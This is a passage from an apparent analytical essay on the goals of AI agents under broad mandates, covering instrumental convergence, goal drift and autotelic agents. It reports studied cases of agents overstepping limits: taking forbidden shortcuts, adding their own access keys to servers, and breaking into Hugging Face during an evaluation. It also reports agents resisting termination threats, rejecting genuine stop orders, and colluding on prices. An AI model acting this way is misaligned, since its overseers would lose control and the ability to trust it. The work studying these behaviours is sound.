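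Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements make accountability unachievable. They list 20 conditions that contribute to this and found 17 of them in the OpenClaw case. The software has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner, and its licence disclaims liability. But "unachievable" seems too strong here. The operator came forward, and the researchers say that new rules could change most of these conditions. The licence is also an arrangement with the software's users, and Shambaugh hadn't agreed to it. The researchers suggest that the law could make certain people liable even when nobody is clearly at fault.

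Responsibility depends on what each party could have foreseen and prevented. Suppose the shop agent agrees with a rival to raise mug prices, as agents did in Vending-Bench. An owner who told it to do whatever it takes is more responsible than one who told it to ask before making any agreement. If the agent ignored that instruction, more of the responsibility falls on its developer. Neither owner could have authorised the deal, because shopkeepers may not fix prices themselves. Customers who overpaid would first need to know whom to claim against, which can be hard to find out. For more than a week, Shambaugh couldn't discover who was running the agent that had attacked him.

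## Subgoals that recur across mandates or outlast them

Agents that run a shop, a food bank, or a sleep study may all set aside 500 euros for emergencies, so a reader couldn't identify an agent's mandate from that subgoal alone. An agent may also keep pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves the mandate, for example by saving money after its owner has told it to spend it. The mandate explains little about either subgoal, whose content might instead come from the structure of planning, the model's training, or the agent's context, which is the text the model reads before each move.

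### The instrumental convergence argument

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, almost whatever their goals were. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into a thesis he calls instrumental convergence. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats their account as the "standard model" of such goals. The argument goes roughly as follows:

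1. Resources, continued operation and information would help an agent achieve a wide range of ends in a wide range of situations.
2. A capable planner can work this out, whatever its own end is.
3. A planner tends to pursue whatever would help it achieve its end.
4. So capable planners with very different ends will tend to pursue resources, continued operation and information.

Bostrom's slightly different list consists of survival, resources, unchanged goals, better thinking and better technology. He fears that a superintelligent machine would threaten humanity even if its only goal were to calculate digits of pi, because people might get in its way and own things it could use. The same subgoals would lead to much milder behavior in the shop agent. It would keep some money in the account, avoid running out of computing credit and learn about its customers, all of which would probably please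 the owner.

If the argument is right, these subgoals come from the structure of planning, so a different mandate or another capable model would have led to the same ones.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more and would probably fail. The third premise leaves out the time a pursuit takes and the chance that it fails. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would delay an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible.

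Gallow then examines whether the tendency appears when nobody knows what the agent wants. He models its desires as a function that gives every possible outcome a random number. If the agent has n options, he counts an option as weakly convergent when the agent's chance of choosing it is above 1/n. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving the agent's desires and having more choices later, but none towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources.

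A small example illustrates the bias towards later choices. Suppose an agent can sign a contract now, which leads to one outcome, or wait and choose between two others. If its desires are random, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits with a probability of 2/3. Waiting might leave it with less money, so Gallow distinguishes this bias from a desire for power.

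Some defenders of the argument suggest that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligent agent, so it would pursue them anyway. Gallow replies that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this assumes something about its desires. A better defense, for agents under mandates, is that their ends aren't random. People mostly ask for things that take money, time and access, such as a bigger shop or a larger donation. Convergence may therefore be more common among real mandates than among all possible ends, but then it comes partly from what principals tend to want.

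Other philosophers dispute particular steps. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, which is one of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't neglecting the means to any of its current goals. Gallow, however, does find a bias towards preserving desires. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two existing accounts supports the dangerous version. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that the argument's strength is unsettled. They add that an agent could want power without wanting it enough to destroy everyone else, much as states compete without annihilating one another.

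### Tests on language models

Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval in 2025. A model describes what it would do in each of 76 scenarios, without taking any action, and a second model judges whether the answer involves something like evading shutdown, copying itself or deceiving people.

Many of the prompts invite the behaviour. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked for its plans, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". In another, the model is told that its boss may replace it if he thinks the project will fail.

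Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the benchmark to test 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. The judge found instrumental behaviour in 25.0 per cent of answers after the model had trained on example answers, and in 38.2 per cent after it had trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The figure rose to 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Two judges agreed on 88 per cent of the answers at the end but only 55 per cent at the peak, so the exact peak figure is doubtful.

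The scenarios were identical throughout, so training must have caused most of the change. It didn't simply raise the rate, as one might expect if reinforcement learning made the model a more determined planner. But because the prompts were fixed, the comparison can't show how much of the 25 or 46 per cent was due to the prompts themselves.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short ending to each scenario prompt. One version encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Qwen3-30B Instruct showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69 per cent of answers with the first ending and 2.82 per cent with the second. The study did not test the scenarios without an ending, so the model's ordinary rate could be anywhere between the two.

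Newer tests give agents real tools and less encouragement. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks, ten per session. It looked for actions that gained resources, access or persistence beyond what the task needed, such as an agent adding its own key to a server it was configuring. A judge model flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4 per cent of all tasks. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases were probably confusion, because it could see the names of upcoming tasks and sometimes started them without instructions.

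In half of the sessions, the prompt included a threat to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests. The threat alone didn't raise the average rate, which was 1 per cent with the threat and 2 per cent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did respond by returning to tasks it had failed, and openly gave its goal as getting above 70 per cent. Azarm and colleagues classify this as self-preservation, but the prompt had made survival depend on passing tests, and most principals would want those tasks repaired anyway.

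The most informative test varies the reasons for misbehaving. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. For example, an agent that needs to cover a cloud-computing shortfall can ask for more money or take another team's credits. Agents used the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. These are six of the eight versions of the tasks, with 210 runs each:

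| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| The rules permit it, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| The rules forbid it, but the official route is blocked | 37 |

The agent had permission in 18 of the 86 cases. The drop from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stopped being useful is good evidence that agents took it as a means to an end, which supports the convergence argument's account of how agents plan. Telling the agents that success was critical had no effect.

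The models behaved differently under the same incentives, so the structure of planning explains only part of their behavior. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the cloud-credit task, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Whether an agent pursues a useful but forbidden means seems to depend heavily on how its developer trained it.

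None of these tests directly measures convergence. A direct test would give agents different goals but the same tools and surroundings, then check which subgoals they share. For example, researchers could tell copies of the shop agent to grow revenue, clear old stock or raise money for a food bank. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did vary the task, but three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so the opportunities in each task clearly mattered.

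Agents with different mandates may share the subgoal of finding out how they are scored, since this information helps with any scored task. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

Training can also make an agent pursue something useless. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a simple grid game in which an agent needs a key to open a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the key still changed the agent's route. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Someone who saw only the version with the door would have attributed the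 agent's pursuit of the key to planning.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For instance, an agent that checks answers for a team of agents may keep rejecting ones that are already good enough. The AI Village's o3, which kept leaving its assigned goals for spreadsheets, may be another example, but nobody has isolated the cause.

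Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested drift with a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owned, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to notice this, sell the high-emission stocks and buy cleaner ones. The profit phase lasted up to 64 trading quarters, which took over 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the test covered the next ten quarters.

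The researchers measured drift in two ways, each by comparison with an agent that had never had a profit phase. Drift through action was the shortfall in the share of the available money that the agent put into clean stocks. Drift through inaction was the excess share of the fund that remained in high-emission stocks. If 30 per cent remained, compared with 5 per cent for the other agent, the score would be

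0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 quarters, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action, so the agents were better at resuming the assigned goal than at undoing the results of the temporary one. A shop agent with the same weakness might stop ordering stock for a cancelled sale but leave the sale prices on the website.

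A long context alone didn't seem to cause this. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the profit phase but replaced the agent's own replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of random replies. They conclude that models tend to continue the pattern of behaviour in their context. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies random text also scores as drifting, even if it isn't pursuing profit.

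Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. This time the goal was profit, and messages urged the agents to care about emissions instead. Over 30 steps, the new models hardly drifted. But when Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, they mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

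Menon and colleagues also ran a test similar to the earlier withdrawal test. After 15 steps, they replaced profit with low emissions in the system prompt, without announcing the change. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Claude that reasons at length before acting usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. The agent's own past messages still reflected the old goal, and new messages also urged it towards profit. These failures are therefore good evidence that the context can supply a goal after the instruction is gone, but they don't show how much of the effect came from the agent's past messages and how much from the new ones.

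Some apparent drift comes from ambiguous instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when its prompt explained that the budget included stocks the fund already owned. Without that line, the model could have read the instruction as allowing it to keep the old stocks. The effect of inherited context varied when Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room, so the rates for the investment fund may not apply to a shop.

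An agent may also continue because it doubts that the principal has withdrawn the task. In the SysAdmin sessions, Azarm and colleagues sent security alerts that told the agent to abandon its work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of them as attempted manipulation. It did so because they arrived as ordinary user messages and anyone who had seen the system prompt could have copied the verification code. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and asked for a signed message. The alerts were genuine, so the agents were wrong to reject them, but an outsider could easily stop an agent that obeyed every such message.

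### Tracing a cash reserve

Suppose the shop owner notices that her agent always keeps 800 euros in the account, although she never asked it to. She can look for the source by running copies of the agent and changing one thing at a time:

- She gives a copy another mandate, such as clearing old stock. If it still keeps a reserve, the words "grow revenue" were probably not the source.
- She makes the reserve useless by promising to pay every unexpected bill herself. If the copy spends the money, it was keeping the reserve as a means, and the subgoal came from planning.
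- She removes the agent's own past messages and notes, but keeps the order history. If the reserve disappears, the agent was continuing a pattern in its context.

If the copy keeps the money even when it has no use for it and no record of saving, the habit probably comes from training or from a line in the standing instructions that she has overlooked.

A subgoal's source can also change over time. The agent might have started saving in spring because a supplier had threatened to demand payment in advance, which was sensible. By autumn the supplier has dropped the demand, but the agent's notes contain sixty entries recording deposits. If the owner replaces the model and keeps the notes, the new model may go on saving too.

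## Between task executors and autotelic agents

A shop agent that keeps saving money after its owner has told it to spend seems to have acquired a goal of its own, but it may only be repeating old entries in its notes, so this behavior isn't enough to make it autotelic. It doesn't fit the description of a task executor either, because nobody gave it a complete goal or a test of success. Classifying it requires a more exact account of what autotelic agents do.

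### What makes an agent autotelic

In AI, the term "autotelic" comes from research on machines that learn somewhat as children do, by making up problems and practising them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) uses it for agents that are intrinsically motivated to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals. Here, "intrinsically motivated" means that the agent produces its own reward for reaching a goal instead of receiving one from an engineer.

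They define a goal as a pair

g = (z, R),

where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. If a robot arm has to move a block, z can be the block's target position, and R can be 1 when the block is within a centimetre of that position and 0 otherwise. "Grow revenue" supplies a rough z, but somebody still has to complete R by deciding which revenue counts and over what period.

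An autotelic agent repeats these steps:

1. It observes its situation and picks a goal.
2. It acts towards the goal and stores what happened.
3. It scores the attempt with its own R. It can also score the attempt against a different goal, so that a block that missed its target still teaches the arm how to reach the place where the block landed.
4. It updates its policy, which is the rule that turns a situation and a goal into an action. It may also update its descriptions of goals, its scoring and its way of picking goals.

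In ordinary multi-goal training, engineers supply the goals and the scoring, and the agent learns only the policy. The most advanced autotelic agents also learn how to describe goals, which goals are available, which one to pick and how to score it. However, Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it picks its own goals, even when engineers have fixed everything else. A robot that chooses its next exercise from a list of ten would meet this looser definition.

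The looser test also depends on what counts as the agent. Agent57, a program that plays video games, chooses at the start of each episode how to balance the game's rewards against a bonus for exploring. Its designers treated the mechanism that makes this choice as separate from the agent, but counting it as part of the agent would make the same program autotelic. Similarly, the rule that the shop agent must always have an unmet target is part of how the agent generates goals if the scaffold belongs to the agent, but it is the developer's instruction if only the model does.

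### Thirty hours on an island

An experiment with current language models comes close to the strict definition. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent called Eko each on its own copy of a small simulated island. Eko was Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. It read text descriptions of the island and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The island had platforms of different heights, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score or task.

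Each run lasted 30 hours. Every hour, the scaffold restored the island and cleared the agent's context, so the agent kept only the files in its workspace. Sessions opened with the word "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, the scaffold sent a message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The researchers cut the agents off from the internet and the simulator's code. In earlier runs without this isolation, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing.

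The agents built towers, climbed, laid out pictures in cubes, used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled with the rock. One agent made a figure on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, first checking its list of earlier figures to avoid repeats. Another claimed a record of 50 throws and catches in a "juggling marathon", then noticed that it had caught the cube each time before the cube could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. In terms of the definition, it had picked a goal, scored its own attempt and then corrected its R.

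Cloos and colleagues compare this behaviour with four features that scholars associate with play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals pursued for their own sake. They take no position on whether the agents enjoy anything. On each feature, a judge model gave Opus 4.7 about five times the score of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The score is a total across all of an agent's episodes, so part of the gap may only reflect Opus being more active. It is also hard to show that the agents pursued goals for their own sake, because the scaffold kept prompting them to continue and they had to do something.

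The evidence about learning is stronger. The researchers gave the 13 experienced agents and 13 new ones an hour each on four assigned goals. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers of five cubes, compared with two of the new ones. A gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The experienced agents also put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest platform, the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new agents. Only three of the experienced agents failed to throw a cube onto the Spire from the ground, compared with more than half of the new ones. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest possible tower.

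The model's weights never changed, so the difference had to come from the files. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this from its notes, its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other three goals stayed the same. Six agents also discovered that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. The researchers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this, because a coding model had added the rule when it wrote the island's program.

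The agents learned mistakes in the same way. One recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours. Another believed it had to build towers by throwing cubes, and it built taller ones after the researchers deleted this belief.

It is less clear how much of the goal content came from the model. A persona file described the agents as curious and easily bored. Five more agents, run without that file and with a shorter prompt, took up about as wide a range of activities, so the persona probably wasn't the main source. But these five still had a notes template with instructions to record techniques and to write down what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, which may explain some of their experiments. Changing the model and its coding program had a larger effect. Five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of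 things, and only one of the ten recorded reaching the Spire.

### Three ways to classify a mandate-driven agent

The simplest view is that an agent under a broad mandate is a task executor with a large task, because it holds every subgoal for the sake of an end that somebody assigned. Falcone and Castelfranchi give this view some support with their account of adoption. An agent adopts a goal when it has the goal because another agent has it, and only for as long as the other agent does. In a later lecture, Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, puts it more exactly:

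x adopts p from y = x has the goal p, relative to x's belief that y has the goal p.

If the shop owner stops wanting revenue and the agent learns this, the agent drops the goal and every subgoal that depended on it. The definition depends on what the agent believes, so an agent can keep an adopted goal for too long without the goal becoming its own. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in the SysAdmin sessions when it mistook genuine orders to stop for manipulation.

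The assigned end doesn't determine everything the agent pursues. It doesn't settle the choice between this quarter's takings and recurring revenue, which is a matter of specification, and it doesn't justify three days of arguing with a critic. Someone who sees the agent as a task executor can reply that it can act for the sake of an end that doesn't determine all its choices. A caterer who chooses the menu for a wedding is still cooking for the couple, and stops if they cancel. Similarly, the agent has no use for its definition of revenue once the mandate is gone. On this view, added aims can count as malfunctions. A lift that stops at the wrong floor is still a lift, and an agent that adds aims is likewise still a task executor.

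The reply is right about specifications, but it stretches the term "task executor". A task executor is supposed to get its test of success from someone else, but an agent that decides what counts as revenue writes part of that test itself. If the term covers that agent too, it no longer distinguishes it from one that changes a price to 9 euros. Treating added aims as malfunctions works well for an occasional lapse, but less well for Claudius, the agent in Project Vend, which went back to giving discounts after agreeing that they made no sense.

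On the opposite view, the shop agent is autotelic in practice. It reads the order history, picks a target, works towards it, decides whether it has met it and writes down what it learned. These are the steps of the autotelic loop, and the agent easily passes the looser test of picking its own goals. Critics would answer that its standard of success comes from the owner, who can also revoke the mandate. If she points out that 200 reviews aren't growth, the agent has failed, even if its notes record a success.

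Borrowing its standards is a weak reason not to call an agent autotelic, because hardly anyone invents their own. Colas and colleagues, who built LMA3, an agent that practises in a simulated kitchen, observe that other people influence most of the goals we care about, such as finishing college or learning the piano. They don't expect an agent that learns in isolation to find goals that matter to people, so LMA3 gets its goals and its scoring from a language model, which they use as a crude model of human interests and common sense. If borrowed standards ruled an agent out, LMA3 wouldn't be autotelic, and neither would most people. Revocability is also a weak reason, because anyone with access to the computer can end a run of Voyager, the Minecraft agent.

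Still, where a standard came from doesn't determine who can change it now. A pianist may owe her love of the piano to a teacher, but she doesn't lose it when the teacher loses interest. The shop agent, however, is supposed to stop pursuing revenue as soon as the owner no longer wants it. Switching off Voyager stops it from mining stone, but that isn't the same as withdrawing a request. The shop agent therefore acts like an autotelic agent within limits that somebody else can change. If it keeps arguing with the critic after the owner has cancelled the mandate, "autotelic" may fairly describe that one aim, but not the whole agent.

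The remaining view is that mandate-driven agents are a distinct kind. They have to decide what their goal amounts to, which a pure task executor does not, and they are accountable to someone else for that decision, unlike a fully autotelic agent.

A sceptic could say that this category is only a point on a scale. The owner can start with "change the price of item 14 to 9 euros" and gradually loosen the instruction to "make the mugs sell better", then "grow revenue", and finally "do something good with the shop". Even the first instruction leaves the agent something to decide, and no single step produces a different kind of agent.

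Two categories can be worth naming even when the change between them is gradual, as with childhood and adulthood. Mandate-driven agents also have a characteristic way of failing: they pass the test they wrote but fail the principal's. In the disputed sale, for example, the agent met its revenue target but the owner was appalled. An agent can't fail this way if it is given a complete test or if its own test is the only one it has to meet.

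This defence works better for the arrangement between agent and principal than for the agent itself. The Eko agents chose their own activities for 30 hours, then built the towers that a one-sentence message assigned them. The message replaced "Begin" in a fresh session, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would abandon its own project halfway through. But the same model, files and tools were close to autotelic in one hour and carried out a task in another. "Mandate-driven" therefore describes an agent's relationship to a principal, much as "tenant" describes a person's relationship to a landlord.

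### Four questions in place of one scale

A single line from task executor to autotelic agent assumes that all the differences between them change together. At least four can change separately:

- who supplies the goal content
- who sets the standard of success
- whether the goals lapse when the principal revokes the mandate
- whether the agent learns from pursuing goals it chose

Even if each of the four questions had only two answers, there would be 16 combinations, and a line that changes one answer at a time would pass through only five. A robot that picks exercises from an engineer's list learns from goals it chose, although it supplies little content and sets no standard. Claudius supplied a good deal of content during its first month but learned very little from its mistakes. Ranking the two on one line would require deciding whether learning matters more than content.

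The questions partly overlap. An agent that sets its own standard of success also supplies goal content, but an agent can invent all its projects under a standard it can't change, such as Vending-Bench's scoring by final bank balance.

The answers for six systems might look like this:

| System | Goal content | Standard of success | Goals lapse on revocation | Learns from goals it chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
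| Coding assistant with a specific request | Mostly the user | The user, often through tests | Yes | Rarely |
| Shop agent told to "grow revenue" | The owner for the end, the agent for most subgoals | Partly the owner, partly the agent | Mostly, apart from added aims | Possibly, through its notes |
| Research agent with an assigned question | People for the question, the agent for methods and definitions | The agent at first, then human reviewers | Probably | Within the project |
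| AI Village agent in a free week | The agent, with hints from organisers and other agents | The agent | Probably, when the organisers assign the next goal | Possibly, through its memory |
| Voyager | The model, guided by the developers' prompt and the game | The model | No mandate to revoke | Yes, by saving code |
| Eko | The model, with some help from the prompts and the island | The agent | No mandate to revoke | Yes, through its notes |

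These entries are judgements, and they depend on the instruction as much as on the system. For example, a coding assistant told to "make this app better" has a broad mandate, much like the shop agent's.

The AI Village agent is the hardest to classify. It has the whole internet to choose from, while Eko had twelve cubes and a rock. But "choose your own goal and pursue it!" is an instruction from the organisers, who can withdraw it. Eko's prompts gave similar permission, but nobody was waiting for a result. The Village summaries also can't show whether agents got better at anything by pursuing goals they had chosen. Finding out would require a comparison like the one on the island, with and without the memory file.

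The shop agent and the research agent do different jobs, but both get a goal from people and have to make it specific. The shop's owner can check the bank account every day, but a university may not learn what its agent meant by "memory" until it receives the paper.

An owner can test her own agent in much the same way. To find out who sets the standard, she can tell the agent that its target is wrong and see whether it changes the target or only apologises. To find out whether it learns, she can delete one lesson from the notes of a copy of the agent and see whether the matching skill gets worse, as Cloos and colleagues did.

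### Older and newer classifications

Several existing classifications also try to describe how far an agent acts for itself. One of the oldest, from Castelfranchi's *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), is the closest to what a broad mandate requires. It distinguishes executive autonomy, in which an agent decides how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, in which an agent has goals of its own. Castelfranchi regards motivational autonomy as the deeper form.

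The shop agent's choice of recurring revenue is hard to classify with only these two categories. It is more than a decision about how to carry out a goal, but the agent made it on the owner's behalf. Castelfranchi's lecture lists a designer, learning, adoption, and reasoning about means as origins of goals, and this list has a similar gap. The agent adopted "grow revenue" and reasoned its way to emailing lapsed customers. But it couldn't have adopted recurring revenue from an owner who had never thought of it, and recurring revenue isn't a means either. The closest match in the lecture is an additional goal that tips the choice between two means, as when two campaigns would raise the same amount and the agent picks the one that spares regular customers.

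His account of autonomy as a relation works better. It treats an agent as autonomous from somebody, about a particular goal, in a particular context. The shop agent is autonomous from the owner about which revenue to pursue, but not about whether to pursue revenue. It may lose the first freedom in December if the owner takes over the Christmas sales. A list of such statements can represent a broad mandate, with one statement for each decision the owner has left open.

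*A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) sorts entities into three tiers. An object has features and can act. An agent is an object with a goal, which may be somebody else's, so a cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee. An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate goals. Greed, for example, doesn't describe a state of the world to bring about, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. Without motivations, every agent would have to get its goals from another agent, in an endless chain.

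"Grow revenue" doesn't fit neatly into any tier. Luck and d'Inverno define a goal as a state of affairs to achieve, and a direction without an amount isn't one. The mandate is more like a motivation such as greed, because it gives the agent a reason to generate definite goals like reaching 4,000 euros. But they treat motivations as internal and not derived from anything else, whereas this one comes from the owner and ends when she says so. The same difficulty arises with one of their examples, a factory robot whose "achievement" motivation consists of fitting tyres to cars, since the factory presumably chose that motivation. If the framework allowed motivations that come from someone else, it could represent a broad mandate quite well.

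More recent classifications are mainly meant to help govern AI agents. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal the agent can pursue, including whether it can break the goal into subgoals. An agent needs a fairly high goal complexity rating to make progress on a mandate like "grow revenue". However, the rating describes the agent's ability, so it doesn't depend on how detailed the owner's instructions are. A product launch with 300 prescribed steps could demand more of the agent than "grow revenue" does, while leaving it almost no subgoals to invent.

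*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, presents a different scheme, with five levels named after the user's role: operator (who directs the work), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer (who only watches). An agent told to "grow revenue" could work at the consultant level, if it asks the owner what she thinks of discounts, or at the observer level, if it never asks. An agent that works through a complete list of price changes overnight would also be at the observer level, although it has no objectives to choose. The levels therefore describe how involved the owner is while the agent works, not how much she left undecided before it started.
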